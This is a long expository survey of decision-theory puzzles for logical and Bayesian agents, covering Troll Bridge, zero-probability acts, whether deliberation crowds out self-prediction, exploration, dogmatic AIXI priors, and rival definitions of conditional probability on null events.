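Real agents don't know every consequence of their axioms, and several readers thought this would let them cross. An agent that is 99% sure of getting 10 can cross without a proof, so its crossing wouldn't show that PA is inconsistent. Demski answers that such an agent still becomes certain of X once it finds a proof of X, so the derivation still works.

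Another reader noticed a gap in this reply. If "X has a proof" means merely that a proof exists, the agent may not have found it and may cross for good reasons. If it means that the agent can find the proof, the search is finite and the ordinary Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Demski refers the reader to Critch's bounded version of the theorem, but concedes that it needs further assumptions and that a limited search won't always find the right proof. One of Critch's assumptions was that the system can check a proof with another proof whose length grows only in proportion to the first proof's length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) relaxes this to polynomial growth, so the bounded theorem at least doesn't depend on unusually efficient checking.

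The hardest case to settle is an agent built on a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which simulated traders bet on them. According to Demski, such an agent, if it explores, may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, then find the Löbian proof and never cross again except to explore. A long record of success wouldn't protect it. *Troll Bridge* omits a proof of this claim. Demski had sketched one in 2017 in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, but warned that he hadn't checked it in detail.

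The 2017 sketch also covers an agent that chooses its policy early, using the market's beliefs after only a little trading. Choosing early helps with several other problems because the agent commits before it learns facts that would lead it to choose badly. It fails here because the agent's beliefs can improve only if the time allowed for choosing grows, and eventually there is enough time to find the proof.

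*passing troll bridge* (2018) finds that the result depends on how much traders may bet. In a standard logical inductor, a trader that backs a proved statement can't lose, so the algorithm lets it bet without limit. Once X has a proof, such a trader can outweigh all the traders betting that the bridge is safe. The agent then believes X and stops crossing, which is the step that Löb's theorem requires. So a standard inductor may well refuse to cross.

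The same post proposes capping each trader's bets according to its wealth. The payoffs in this version are 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for an explosion and 0.5 for staying. A rich trader, the "enforcer", buys whenever the market price of crossing falls below 51 cents. This keeps the price above 50 cents, the value of staying, so the agent crosses on every ordinary round. Traders who bet against the enforcer lose on average, since the bridge blows up only on exploration rounds.

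The argument assumes that news of explosions doesn't arrive sooner than news of safe crossings. It also relies on an unproved conjecture that a poorer gambler making losing bets against a much richer one will almost never catch up. The conjecture is plausible, but a more basic weakness of the solution is that someone has to plant a rich trader who favors crossing. The post itself calls the design "horribly hacky". Demski later made a related criticism of agents that escape the problem because their beliefs follow logic only loosely. Making those beliefs follow logic more closely would improve them by every usual standard but lead the agents to make a worse decision.

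### Does the result depend on details of the program?

One reader objected that the derivation relies on the last line of the agent's program, which tells it to stay if it finds no proofs. In the program above, the agent never reaches that line, because PA always proves that staying yields 0.

The order of the first two lines matters. Suppose the agent first checks whether PA proves that staying yields 10, and stays if so. It then crosses only if PA has no such proof. An inconsistent PA proves everything, so if the agent crosses, PA is consistent and the bridge is safe. This argument can be carried out in PA, so the agent proves that crossing yields 10, and it crosses.

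Demski has two answers to objections of this kind. First, it would be worrying if an agent reasoned sensibly only when its designer happened to choose the right default, because the designer can't know in advance which one is right. Second, the troll can change too. For example, if the probabilistic agent crosses when there's a tie, the troll can also blow up the bridge after a tie. A troll that acts whenever PA proves that the agent won't cross defeats the proof-based agent, whichever order the agent's first two lines are in. This troll works like the red bill that pays nothing if PA proves that the agent won't take it.

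With these altered trolls, the objection that the agent treats the consistency of PA as something it controls no longer applies. The remaining objection is that the agent rejects an action because of a circular argument.

### Is the reasoning sane after all?

Another reader defended the agent by restating its reasoning in plain words. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It would then have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. The bridge would therefore blow up, so the agent should stay.

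Demski agreed that this isn't obviously crazy, but compared it to a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only bad players put their queen in danger, and that a bad player would bungle the next moves, so they reject the winning move. The reader replied that a weak player might be right to distrust such a sacrifice. Demski accepted this for a player who has some independent reason to think the move is bad, but objected to a player whose only reason is that they would play badly after making it.

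He then partly conceded the point about the proof-based agent. It never takes risks, and it can't prove that the bridge is safe, so it does have a reason to regard crossing as a mistake. The probabilistic agent lacks that reason, because it could cross as a calculated risk. This distinction seems right, and it makes the probabilistic version the one that a theory of choice has to address.

A further comment distinguishes two uses of the conditional "if the agent crosses, the bridge explodes." Someone who knows the proof-based agent's code and sees it start to cross should expect an explosion, because the crossing is evidence about the agent's logic. The agent is deciding whether to cross, so it should consider only what crossing would bring about. Demski agreed, but the distinction restates the problem unless someone can say how to compute what a logical agent's action would bring about.

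### Ways out

Demski describes the situation as a catch-22. The chicken rule protects agents from spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls, but agents that use it are vulnerable to Troll Bridge.

One could change the logic so that Löb's theorem no longer holds. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* proposes two such logics of knowledge and belief, and the last line of the derivation wouldn't follow in either. But copies of FairBot need the same theorem to cooperate, so this guard would also stop them from cooperating.

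Another suggestion is to let the agent stop thinking when a line of thought looks harmful. Demski objects that the agent would probably find the Löbian proof before it knew enough to avoid it, because the proof is short and an agent needs a good deal of thought before its beliefs are worth acting on.

In 2021 Demski proposed his own answer, which drops the idea that an agent should judge an action by adding it to what it knows and deducing the rest. Instead, the agent has separate beliefs about what each action would lead to. These beliefs have to match what happens when it takes the action, but they don't have to agree with every proof about actions it doesn't take.

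Suppose such an agent expects 10 from crossing. Even if PA proved X, the agent could still expect 10 and cross for that reason, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. "If X has a proof, X is true" therefore can't be derived, so Löb's theorem can't be used to prove X. Without that proof, the agent's expectations can agree with its ordinary conditional probabilities.

Demski wants them to agree in practice because otherwise, he argues, a bookmaker can offer the agent a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. They need to differ only in the hypothetical case where X has a proof.

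Readers asked where the expectation of 10 comes from, since an agent that just refuses to revise it would not be a model of good reasoning. Demski replied that the agent should learn it, for example by crossing similar bridges. Readers also asked whether the troll could treat ignoring a proof as a dumb reason for crossing. Demski answered that such a troll would punish everyone who doesn't reason by deduction alone, so not crossing would be correct and there would be no puzzle. He hadn't yet constructed an agent of this kind, and he left open what rules would make its expectations and conditional probabilities converge.

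## Acts the agent is certain it will not perform

An agent that reasons with probabilities doesn't need a proof to get into trouble over an option it won't take. It only has to be sure that it won't take it. Pruss (2026), in *A problem with perfectly rational agents and decision theory*, gives a simple case. A coin toss will pay the agent $5 on heads and $1 on tails. The agent can leave the coin fair or load it so that it lands tails three times in four:

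EU(fair) = 1/2 × $5 + 1/2 × $1 = $3

EU(load) = 1/4 × $5 + 3/4 × $1 = $2

A perfectly rational agent therefore leaves the coin fair. But an agent that knows it is perfectly rational gives probability zero to loading the coin. The 1/4 and 3/4 are probabilities conditional on loading, so the ratio formula makes them 0/0, which is undefined. Without them the agent can't calculate the $2 to compare with the $3, so it has no reason to leave the coin fair. It then can't be sure that it won't load the coin, so it gives loading a probability above zero. This lets it calculate the $2 again, and the argument repeats.

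One reader suggested Judea Pearl's do-operator, which sets a variable to a chosen value in a causal model. The probability of heads given do(load) is 1/4 whether or not the agent loads the coin. Another suggested using the probability that the coin would land heads if the agent loaded it. Both are versions of causal decision theory (CDT), and both give the $2.

Pruss doubts that this solves the problem, because a perfectly rational agent can't load the coin, so the do-operator sets a variable to a value it can't have. He illustrates this by adding a one-cent bonus for being perfectly rational by nature. Leaving the coin fair now pays $3.01. Loading it pays $2.01 if the agent keeps its nature in the imagined case, but $2.00 if choosing the lower payoff shows that the agent was never perfectly rational.

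The do-operator seems to give $2.01, since it changes an act without changing the act's causes. The imagined agent is then still perfectly rational but chooses irrationally. The one-cent difference doesn't affect the decision, but Pruss also suggests a $10 bonus for not being perfectly rational by nature, which can. If the agent keeps its nature, loading still pays $2 and leaving the coin fair is better. If loading reveals a different nature, it pays $12 and is the better choice, so it no longer reveals any lack of rationality.

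Pruss (2026), in *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events*, gives two reasons to be dissatisfied with the natural reply that nobody is perfectly rational, so every option has some chance of being taken. First, even an imperfect person may have no chance at all of choosing a year of torture over a donut, and choosing the donut should count as rational if any choice does. Second, I. J. Good's theorem on the value of information needs a perfectly rational agent. On its usual interpretation, it shows that, under some independence conditions, more information never lowers the expected value of a perfectly rational choice. For example, a perfectly rational agent deciding whether to take an umbrella can always ignore a free weather forecast. An imperfect agent might misread the forecast and do worse, so the claim is false of imperfect agents. The mathematics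 still holds, but it's hard to say whom it describes if an agent that is certain to maximise expected utility can't calculate the utilities. Pruss thinks one could probably restate the theorem for agents that come closer and closer to perfection, but he would prefer to avoid this.

The problem is worse for an agent that knows its own source code. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, standard Bayesian agents give probability 1 to every logical truth, so such an agent knows its action before it compares its options. Choosing a whole policy, as updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends, doesn't help. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) considers a version of UDT that evaluates each policy by conditioning on the statement that the agent's program outputs it. That statement is false for every policy but one, and so has probability zero.

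### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

Another of Pruss's readers proposed that the agent should not use P(load) = 0 while deciding, because it learns this number only by finishing the decision. Philosophers have debated a more general form of this idea since the 1970s, under Isaac Levi's slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?*, separates two claims:

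- **Weak thesis:** an agent who is choosing does not give probability zero or one to any of the options.
- **Strong thesis:** an agent who is choosing does not give the options any probabilities at all.

Both concern only the choice the agent is making now. Most defenders allow people to predict other people's choices and their own future ones.

Wolfgang Spohn's simplest argument for the strong thesis is that probabilities for an agent's own acts would have no use, because people choose the act they like best, however likely they are to choose it. He also argues that bets can't measure such probabilities. Normally, someone who will pay up to $45 for a bet that returns $100 if it rains gives rain a probability of 0.45. But suppose act A is worth $4 less to an agent than act B, and someone offers the agent a bet on A. If the bet costs $10 and returns $15, the agent can take it, do A and gain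 $5, which more than makes up the difference. If it costs $4 and returns $6, the gain is only $2, so the agent should decline it and do B. The price is two-thirds of the return in both cases, so the agent's willingness to bet depends on the size of the gain and doesn't measure a probability.

Levi also argues from bets. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, and someone offers a bet that returns $10 if the agent does A. An agent who takes the bet and does A loses nothing at any price up to $10. If betting prices measure probabilities, A therefore has probability one and B has probability zero. Levi also holds that an act isn't an option for an agent who is certain they won't do it, so B is not an option. The same reasoning removes every option that a theory of choice would advise against. The theory could then never rule out an available option, and its principles would be "vacuously applicable"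 (Levi 2007, *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*). To avoid this, Levi denies that agents should assign their options probabilities for calculating expected values.

Rabinowicz replies that Levi has shown only that the agent would accept a package consisting of the bet and the act. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate without being sure of changing lanes. Similarly, an agent with any doubt about doing A should not pay $10 for a bet that returns $10 if it does A. Levi answers that the agent controls the whole package, so there can be no doubt about A. He says that an agent who has to consider the bet separately from the act is no longer deliberating about the act.

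Rabinowicz concedes that bets can't measure the probabilities of an agent's current options, because offering the bet changes what the agent is likely to do. But he blames the method of measurement and concludes that the probabilities may still exist. This seems right. An object still has a temperature even if the thermometer heats it and so gives a bad reading.

He also finds uses for the probabilities. Someone short of time may reasonably give less thought to an unattractive option that they will probably reject. In Death in Damascus, the man's changing expectation of where he will go explains why he can't settle on a city. Spohn replied that these uses belong to a theory of how people deliberate, and that decision theory is not such a theory.

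James Joyce, a defender of CDT, thinks that agents need beliefs about their own acts to understand themselves as causing those acts. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) discusses his account at length. On this account, an agent's belief that it will decide to do A grows stronger as A comes to look better. The belief is also self-fulfilling, so the agent can hold it without the usual evidence. Yet Joyce agrees with Levi that an act's probability should play no part in calculating its expected utility, because "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always a fallacy.

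Hájek raises further objections to the strong thesis in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. Someone deliberating about wine is uncertain what they will order, and probability is the best theory of uncertainty. They can surely judge that they are more likely to order red wine than a shot of petrol. The thesis also implies that their probability of ordering red vanishes when they start deliberating and reappears when they stop, though they learn nothing at either moment. It would rule out probabilities for some events besides the agent's own acts, too. If a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he can't give a probability to her worrying either.

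In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) reply that such gaps are familiar. An airport arrivals board shows no time while its flaps are turning, and a detective thinking through new evidence no longer holds her old opinion about the butler but doesn't yet have a new one. They argue that deliberation is a kind of updating. They also give a deeper reason for the gap. A person who asks "what will I do now?" normally answers by working out what to do, not by examining evidence about themselves as an observer would.

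They think much of the dispute is about words. For example, a phone could predict its owner's order from past orders while the owner was still reading the menu. Whether the owner then "has" a probability for that order depends on whether the phone counts as part of the agent. Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* takes a middle position. Someone who has kept 30% of their exercise resolutions and is considering training for a marathon should not treat that figure like a 30% chance of getting a place by lottery, because keeping the resolution is up to them, but the figure is still a good reason to find a training partner.

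Under Rabinowicz's weak thesis, Pruss's agent would have to assign loading the coin a probability above zero, so the ratio formula could be used. Levi's own weak thesis would still allow the zero, because it requires only that each option remain a serious possibility, and a serious possibility can have probability zero, as a particular infinite sequence of coin tosses does. Under the strong thesis, the agent would not assign any probability to loading the coin, not even zero, so the ratio formula would have no denominator.

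The 1/4 then has to come from somewhere else. Rabinowicz and Levi allow an agent to have probabilities for consequences given acts without having probabilities for the acts. Popper functions, which take conditional probability as basic, are one way to make this precise. Joyce's point supports the same approach, because the ratio formula uses an act's probability as a denominator in calculating the act's expected utility.

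The strong thesis is expensive where someone predicts the agent. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the agent gives a probability of 0.9 to a correct prediction, whichever choice it makes, and a probability of 0.9 to making the predicted choice, whichever prediction it is. Let a be the probability that the agent takes one box and b the probability that the predictor expects this. Then

a = 0.9 × b + 0.1 × (1 − b)

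b = 0.9 × a + 0.1 × (1 − a)

The only solution is a = b = 1/2. Rabinowicz points out that conditional probabilities in both directions can fix the probabilities of the acts. An agent that must not assign probabilities to its own acts therefore can't hold all four of these ordinary-looking opinions about the predictor. Levi accepts a consequence of this kind and denies that Newcomb's problem, as usually described, is a proper decision problem. That is hard for program designers to accept, since other programs may well predict what their programs do.

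### Why a little uncertainty is not enough

Because hardware can fail, even a program that knows its code perfectly might give every action some small probability, as Rabinowicz's weak thesis requires. Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why this often doesn't help.

An agent that is uncertain about its situation can still have the original problem. For example, if it is 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, it can find the usual spurious proof for that case and act on it.

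The other reason is that a conditional expectation can be well defined and still be unreasonable. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and it almost always goes left. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and the damage would have many other bad effects. Let going left be worth 5. Going right is worth 10 to a working agent and −100 to a damaged one, and the agent gives a probability of one in a million to going right. All of that probability falls on cases of damage, so

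E(utility | right) = −100

The ratio formula works here. The agent goes left because it expects −100 from going right, and going right remains a sign of damage because a working agent always goes left. If the agent had expected 10 from going right, it would have gone right, and that expectation would also have been correct.

As a defender of CDT would object, going right doesn't cause the damage, and an agent with the correct causal model would ignore the damage. But the agent has to get that model from somewhere, and it has never seen a working agent go right.

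### Bets that never come due

An agent that learns from experience can also keep a false belief about an action it doesn't take. Garrabrant gives an example in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* using a logical inductor, a market-like model of belief about logic.

*Logical Induction* (2016) defines the conditional probability of A given B in such a market as the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B, capped at 1. The usual definition doesn't need the cap, but here prices may not yet reflect the fact that "A and B" can't be more likely than B. The paper proves that conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence produces another logical inductor, whose axioms include that sentence.

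This theorem guarantees nothing when the original axioms refute the sentence being conditioned on. A market counts as a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. Profits are judged across the possibilities that the proofs found so far leave open. Once those proofs refute the sentence, no possibilities remain in which it holds, so no trader can go on to make unlimited profits in one. Any prices would then satisfy the definition vacuously.

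In Garrabrant's example, an agent repeatedly chooses between $5 and $10, each time taking the one with the higher expected payoff according to the market. One trader starts with most of the market's money and spends it all on conditional contracts. These push the expected payoff of taking the $5 to its correct value and that of taking the $10 to something lower, such as 0. The agent therefore takes the $5.

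The trader's bets about the $5 were accurate, and its bets about the $10 are void because they applied only if the agent took the $10. The trader therefore loses no money and can do the same in the next round. Traders who know that the $10 pays 10 can't profit, because their bets are void too, and they don't have enough money to change the price.

A reader suggested making the market assign each action at least some small probability. Another replied that this isn't enough, because the trader loses money only if the agent sometimes actually takes the $10.

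Nobody has shown that a trader like this would come to dominate a real market. One commenter defended the example as worst-case analysis, since the behavior of these markets is hard to work out precisely, but admitted it was uncertain how far the example applies to real systems. In this particular game, the agent takes the $10 if the market gives probability 1 to whatever someone has already proved and its prices satisfy simple logical relations. But this fix requires a proof of what the $10 pays, and Garrabrant meant the example to illustrate decisions in which the agent can't find such proofs and has to learn from experience.

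### Exploration and what it teaches

Epsilon-exploration makes the agent take each action at random with a small probability ε, so the rich trader's bets about the $10 are sometimes settled. The trader loses money each time because the bets are wrong. In Garrabrant's model, the exploring agent ends up taking the $10 in all but a small proportion of rounds, at most about ε.

Exploration also helps the agent that fears the cosmic ray. Suppose it now goes right at random 1% of the time, while damage still makes it go right once in a million times. Nearly all cases of going right then involve a working agent:

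E(utility | right) = (0.01 × 10 − 0.000001 × 100) / 0.010001 ≈ 9.99

This is more than the 5 for going left, so the agent starts to go right.

The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it could, it might treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule that makes the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do. The agent also has to face similar decisions many times.

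Exploration also shows only what happens when the agent takes an action unpredictably, and taking the same action routinely may have different results. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it. A theft that results from random exploration may go well for the agent, because the interviewer may be unable to foresee it or may see no point in punishing a single random lapse. The agent then learns that stealing has good results. But if it adopts stealing as its normal behavior, the interviewer will see this and refuse to hire it.

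*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* makes the same point with the two bills. Suppose the agent receives the bill it takes, plus $100 multiplied by the predicted probability, p, that it takes the $5. The predictor knows exactly as much as the agent does, so it can't tell when the agent will explore. When the agent does explore, p is already fixed:

| Bill taken while exploring | Payoff |
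|---|---|
| $5 | 5 + 100p |
| $10 | 10 + 100p |

Taking the $10 pays $5 more than taking the $5, whatever p is, so the agent learns to take the $10 almost every time. The predictor learns this too, p falls close to zero, and the agent gets about $10 a round. An agent that reliably took the $5 would get about $105 a round.

The same thing happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate the agent. Even if the two start out cooperating, the opponent can't foresee a random defection, so the agent does better in that round by defecting. The agent learns to defect, and the opponent learns to expect it. An agent that uses evidential decision theory (EDT) should be able to cooperate, but exploration breaks the connection between its choice and its opponent's in exactly the rounds it learns from.

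A defender of CDT would recommend taking the $10 anyway, since taking the $5 doesn't change a prediction already made. Exploring agents therefore get CDT's answers in these cases, whichever theory their designers had in mind, so CDT's endorsement doesn't show that exploration is a neutral way to find out what actions lead to.

### A fear that the agent never tests

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. Its prior gives some probability to every environment that a computer could simulate, and it chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI treats its actions as inputs from outside the environment, so it never divides by the probability of its own action. Its estimates for actions it doesn't take are therefore always well defined, but they can stay badly wrong forever.

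AIXI can use many different priors that meet this description. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter construct one that they call the dogmatic prior. They start with an ordinary prior, ξ, and any policy that a computer could follow. They then describe an environment, ν, that behaves just as ξ predicts while the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever departs from the policy, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. The dogmatic prior combines the two, with nearly all the weight on ν:

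½ν + (ε/2)ξ

(The weights don't have to add up to 1, because this kind of prior can leave some probability unassigned.)

While AIXI follows the policy, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so the odds between them stay at 1 to ε no matter what AIXI observes.

Suppose ε = 0.01 and the greatest possible future reward is 1. AIXI then assigns a probability of about 0.99 to going to hell if it departs from the policy, so it expects a reward of at most about 0.01 from departing. Now suppose it is choosing between two slot machines. The left one pays 0.1 on average, the right one pays 0.9, and the policy is always to play the left one. AIXI expects 0.1 from the left machine and at most about 0.01 from the right one, so it never plays the right machine and never learns that doing so doesn't lead to hell.

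*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow any computable policy whose rewards stay above some fixed positive level. For example, AIXI can get stuck on one slot machine or repeat the same loop of actions forever. These choices are optimal under its prior, so AIXI has made no calculation error. Leike and Hutter also prove that if AIXI has a finite lifetime, every policy is optimal under some such prior. The 2016 work concludes that AIXI gives only a theory of intelligence relative to the choice of prior.

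The result matters even if nobody would choose a dogmatic prior on purpose, because it undermines the hope that AIXI would do well with any prior that considers every computable environment. Enough experience was supposed to correct a bad start, but with a dogmatic prior the agent's actions prevent it from getting that experience.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding exploration, for example by Thompson sampling. The agent then picks an environment at random, according to its current beliefs, and for a while does what would be best in that environment. With the figures above, about one pick in a hundred would come from ξ. Sooner or later the agent would pick an environment in which the right machine is better, play that machine and find that it gives reward. This would refute ν, and the agent would no longer expect the threat to be carried out. But if the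 threat were real, playing the right machine would leave the agent with no reward for the rest of its life.

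## Conditional probability on events of probability zero, and moves that rational players never make

Scientists often condition on events of probability zero. If a temperature can take any value on a continuous scale, each exact value has probability zero, yet it makes sense to ask how likely rain is when the temperature is exactly 20 degrees. Players in a game do something similar when they plan a reply to a move that no rational opponent would make. Mathematicians and game theorists have several ways to define the conditional probabilities that the ratio formula leaves undefined, but an agent's ordinary beliefs do very little to determine what their values should be.

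### A point on the equator

Suppose someone picks a random point on the surface of a perfectly round Earth. The equator has no area, so the probability of hitting it is zero. But if the point is on the equator, the probability that it lies in the western hemisphere is surely 1/2. The ratio formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. Hájek uses this example from Émile Borel to show that the formula fails to define other conditional probabilities besides P(B|B), which should be 1 whenever B is possible.

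Possible events of probability zero are unavoidable on a continuous scale. Among mutually exclusive events, at most two can have a probability of 1/2 or more, at most three can have 1/3 or more, and so on, so all the events with positive probability can be put on a numbered list. A dart can land on more points than any numbered list can hold. Almost all of these points therefore have probability zero, unless their probabilities are infinitesimal, vague or undefined. Hájek proposes treating conditional probability as basic and defining ordinary probability from it.

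He also argues from objective chance. Many philosophers think that in a deterministic world anything that isn't going to happen has chance zero. The chance of an eclipse this afternoon, given that there is one this afternoon, should be 1 in any world. But the ratio formula leaves it undefined in a deterministic world where no eclipse occurs. The meaning of "given" shouldn't depend on physics in this way.

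Easwaran accepts the continuous cases but not all the others. Supposing that a die landed even, after learning that it landed odd, requires taking back a belief. Easwaran thinks conditional probability is for adding beliefs, and he knows of no version that handles taking them back. He also suggests that a deliberating agent's acts may be part of the background against which probabilities exist, and so may not need probabilities themselves.

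### The Borel–Kolmogorov paradox

Even the continuous cases are less clear than they look. On the circle through Greenwich and both poles, a third of the length lies within 30 degrees of the equator, and another third lies within 30 degrees of a pole. It seems obvious that a random point on this circle is equally likely to be in either part.

On the whole globe, however, half the surface lies within 30 degrees of the equator and only about 13% within 30 degrees of a pole. Suppose someone is about to learn which line of longitude a random point is on. If every possible answer would lower their probability that the point is near the equator from 1/2 to 1/3, they know in advance that this probability will fall. A bookmaker who also knows this can guarantee that they lose money. To avoid that, they must assign a probability of 1/2 to the part of each line near the equator.

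But the choice of poles is arbitrary. If we move the poles to the two points where this circle crosses the equator, the stretches that were near the equator are now near the poles. The same argument then gives them a probability of about 13%, although the circle and the points on it haven't changed.

The two answers come from two ways of approaching the circle. A thin wedge between neighbouring lines of longitude is widest at the equator and shrinks to nothing at the poles, so most of its area is near the equator. A thin band of constant width around the circle has its area spread evenly. Both shrink to the same circle, but they give different probabilities to its arcs. Hájek adds that a band wider in the west than in the east would give the western half of the equator a probability above 1/2.

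Andrey Kolmogorov, whose axioms are the standard ones for probability, concluded that the probability of A given B also depends on the set of alternatives from which B comes. Critics object that a statistician who learns only that B happened still needs an answer. Easwaran replies that there is always a set of alternatives in the background, and that it matters in everyday cases too. Suppose two of three prisoners will die in the morning. The third prisoner asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard names the first. If the guard picks evenly when both of the others will die, the third prisoner's chance of survival is still 1/3. It would be a mistake to think it has risen to 1/2, because the prisoner has learned that the guard named the first prisoner when the alternative was naming the second. In a decision, the alternatives are the available acts, so Easwaran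 sees no problem in making the probabilities depend on them.

Myrvold (2014), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, is more sceptical. He argues that the description of the globe doesn't determine any answer, and that people who find one obvious have assumed symmetry without noticing. Even with only two points, the answer can depend on how the event is described. Let X be a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Given that X is either 1/4 or 3/4, each seems to have probability 1/2. But X is 1/4 or 3/4 exactly when its square root is 1/2 or about 0.87, and the square root is more likely to fall near 0.87 than near 1/2. Conditioning on small equal intervals around those two square roots gives X = 1/4 a probability of about 0.37. Myrvold concludes that probabilities conditional on null events are mostly more trouble than they are worth, and he asks people who use them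 to specify their values.

### Popper functions and their relatives

The best-known way to make conditional probability basic is due to Karl Popper. Koons (2025), in *Popper Functions*, gives these axioms:

1. For some D and E, P(D|E) is not 1.
2. P(A|A) = 1.
3. P(A|C and B) = P(A|B and C).
4. P(B and A|C) = P(A and B|C).
5. P(A|B) + P(not-A|B) = 1, unless P(C|B) = 1 for every C.
6. P(A and B|C) = P(A|B and C) × P(B|C).

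The ordinary probability of A is its probability given something trivially true. Axiom 6 then gives the ratio formula whenever P(B) is above zero, but it does not determine P(A|B) when P(B) is zero.

The exception in axiom 5 covers contradictions. Given a contradiction, every statement has probability 1, including the contradiction's negation, which is the probabilistic counterpart of the principle of explosion. This is also why Popper functions don't help someone take back a belief. If they learn A and later learn not-A, they end up conditioning on "A and not-A", which gives every statement probability 1.

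Popper's axioms allow an event of probability zero to behave normally as a condition, as a point's lying on the equator should, but they don't require it. *Conditional Probability in the Light of Qualitative Belief Change* (Makinson 2011) compares the options. One convention gives every statement probability 1 whenever the condition has probability zero. This is tidy but brings back vacuous truth, because a student who is certain not to study would be certain both to pass and to fail if they did study. A version due to Janina Hosiasson-Lindenbaum instead requires every consistent condition to behave normally, so the probabilities of passing and failing would add up to 1.

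Alfréd Rényi's system starts with a list of the events on which one may condition. For each event B on the list, the probabilities given B are never negative, P(B|B) is 1, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up, even for an infinite sequence of them. A product rule like axiom 6 links the different conditions. Rényi mainly wanted to describe cases with no ordinary probabilities. For example, the standard axioms rule out giving every whole number the same probability, but in his system each number from 1 to 10 can have probability 1/10, given that the number is in that range. The early version of his theory allows some null conditions. His later version adds an axiom that excludes them, so it doesn't help with the equator, although philosophers often mention him alongside Popper.

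### Layers of belief and infinitely small numbers

Lexicographic probability gives the agent a list of probability functions instead of one. The agent ordinarily uses the first. If an event occurs that the first function gave probability zero, the agent moves down the list to a function that gave the event positive probability and applies the ratio formula there. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, describes the list as a series of hypotheses about how the world works, and says the agent drops a hypothesis only after seeing something that the hypothesis ruled out.

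When there are finitely many possibilities, a Popper function amounts to a list whose layers don't overlap. Lists with overlapping layers can express more. In Halpern's example, the first layer gives two states equal probability and the second gives all its probability to state 1. The agent prefers a $1 bet on state 1 to a $1 bet on state 2, but would switch if the prize on state 2 were any larger.

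Infinitesimals are positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive number. If an event has infinitesimal probability 3ε and a part of it has probability 2ε, the ratio formula works as usual and gives the part a conditional probability of 2/3. Halpern shows that with finitely many possibilities, infinitesimal probabilities and lexicographic lists rank all bets the same way, since a list of two functions behaves like the first plus ε times the second. With infinitely many possibilities, infinitesimals can represent more than the lists can.

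Infinitesimal probabilities give the best chance of keeping regularity, the requirement that no possible event has probability zero. Ordinary real-valued probabilities can't satisfy it for a dart thrown at a board, because almost every point must get probability zero. One objection to regularity is that learning something with certainty breaks it. Hájek also points out that an all-knowing being, who is certain which possible world is actual, would count as irrational. Makinson adds that Rudolf Carnap's version of the requirement removes the distinction between what is impossible and what is merely as improbable as can be.

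All these systems allow probabilities conditional on null events to have values, but none determines which values are right. Pruss (2015) shows this in *Mixing and matching conditional probabilities* with what he calls a "frankenfunction". It combines any two Popper functions defined on the same events, using the first for conditions to which the first gives positive probability and the second for all others. The result is another Popper function. Two agents can therefore agree on every ordinary probability and disagree completely about what to expect if a null event happens, without either breaking an axiom.

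### How the limit decides

A natural way to choose a value for a probability conditional on a null event is to give the event a small probability e and take the limit as e shrinks to zero. Makinson thinks this is often the most practical method. But the limit can depend on how the probabilities shrink.

Take again the agent that nearly always goes left. Going left is worth 5, and going right is worth 10 to a working agent and −100 to a damaged one. Suppose damage makes the agent go right with probability e, and an ordinary slip makes it go right with probability e². Then

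E(utility | right) = (−100 × e + 10 × e²) / (e + e²) = (−100 + 10e) / (1 + e)

This is about −98.9 when e is 0.01, and it tends to −100 as e shrinks, so the agent should go left.

Now swap the rates, so that slips have probability e and damage has probability e²:

E(utility | right) = (10 − 100e) / (1 + e)

When e is 0.01, the expected value of going right is about 8.9, and it tends to 10 as e shrinks, so going right now looks better than going left. In both cases the probability of going right tends to zero, so the agent ends up with the same ordinary beliefs about what it will do. The cases differ only in how fast the probabilities of damage and slips shrink relative to each other. If damage and slips are equally likely, the expected value of going right is −45, and other fixed proportions give every value between −100 and 10.

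If an engineer has data showing whether damage is more common than slips, the engineer should use it, and the event doesn't really have probability zero. If nobody has such data, taking a limit only replaces an arbitrary choice of value with an arbitrary choice of rates.

### Threats that cost nothing

Game theorists ran into the same problem with plans for situations that never arise. Suppose a company is deciding whether to enter a market that another company, the incumbent, monopolizes. If it enters, the incumbent can share the market or start a price war.

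| What happens | Entrant gets | Incumbent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | 4 |
| Entrant comes in, incumbent shares | 2 | 2 |
| Entrant comes in, incumbent starts a price war | −1 | −1 |

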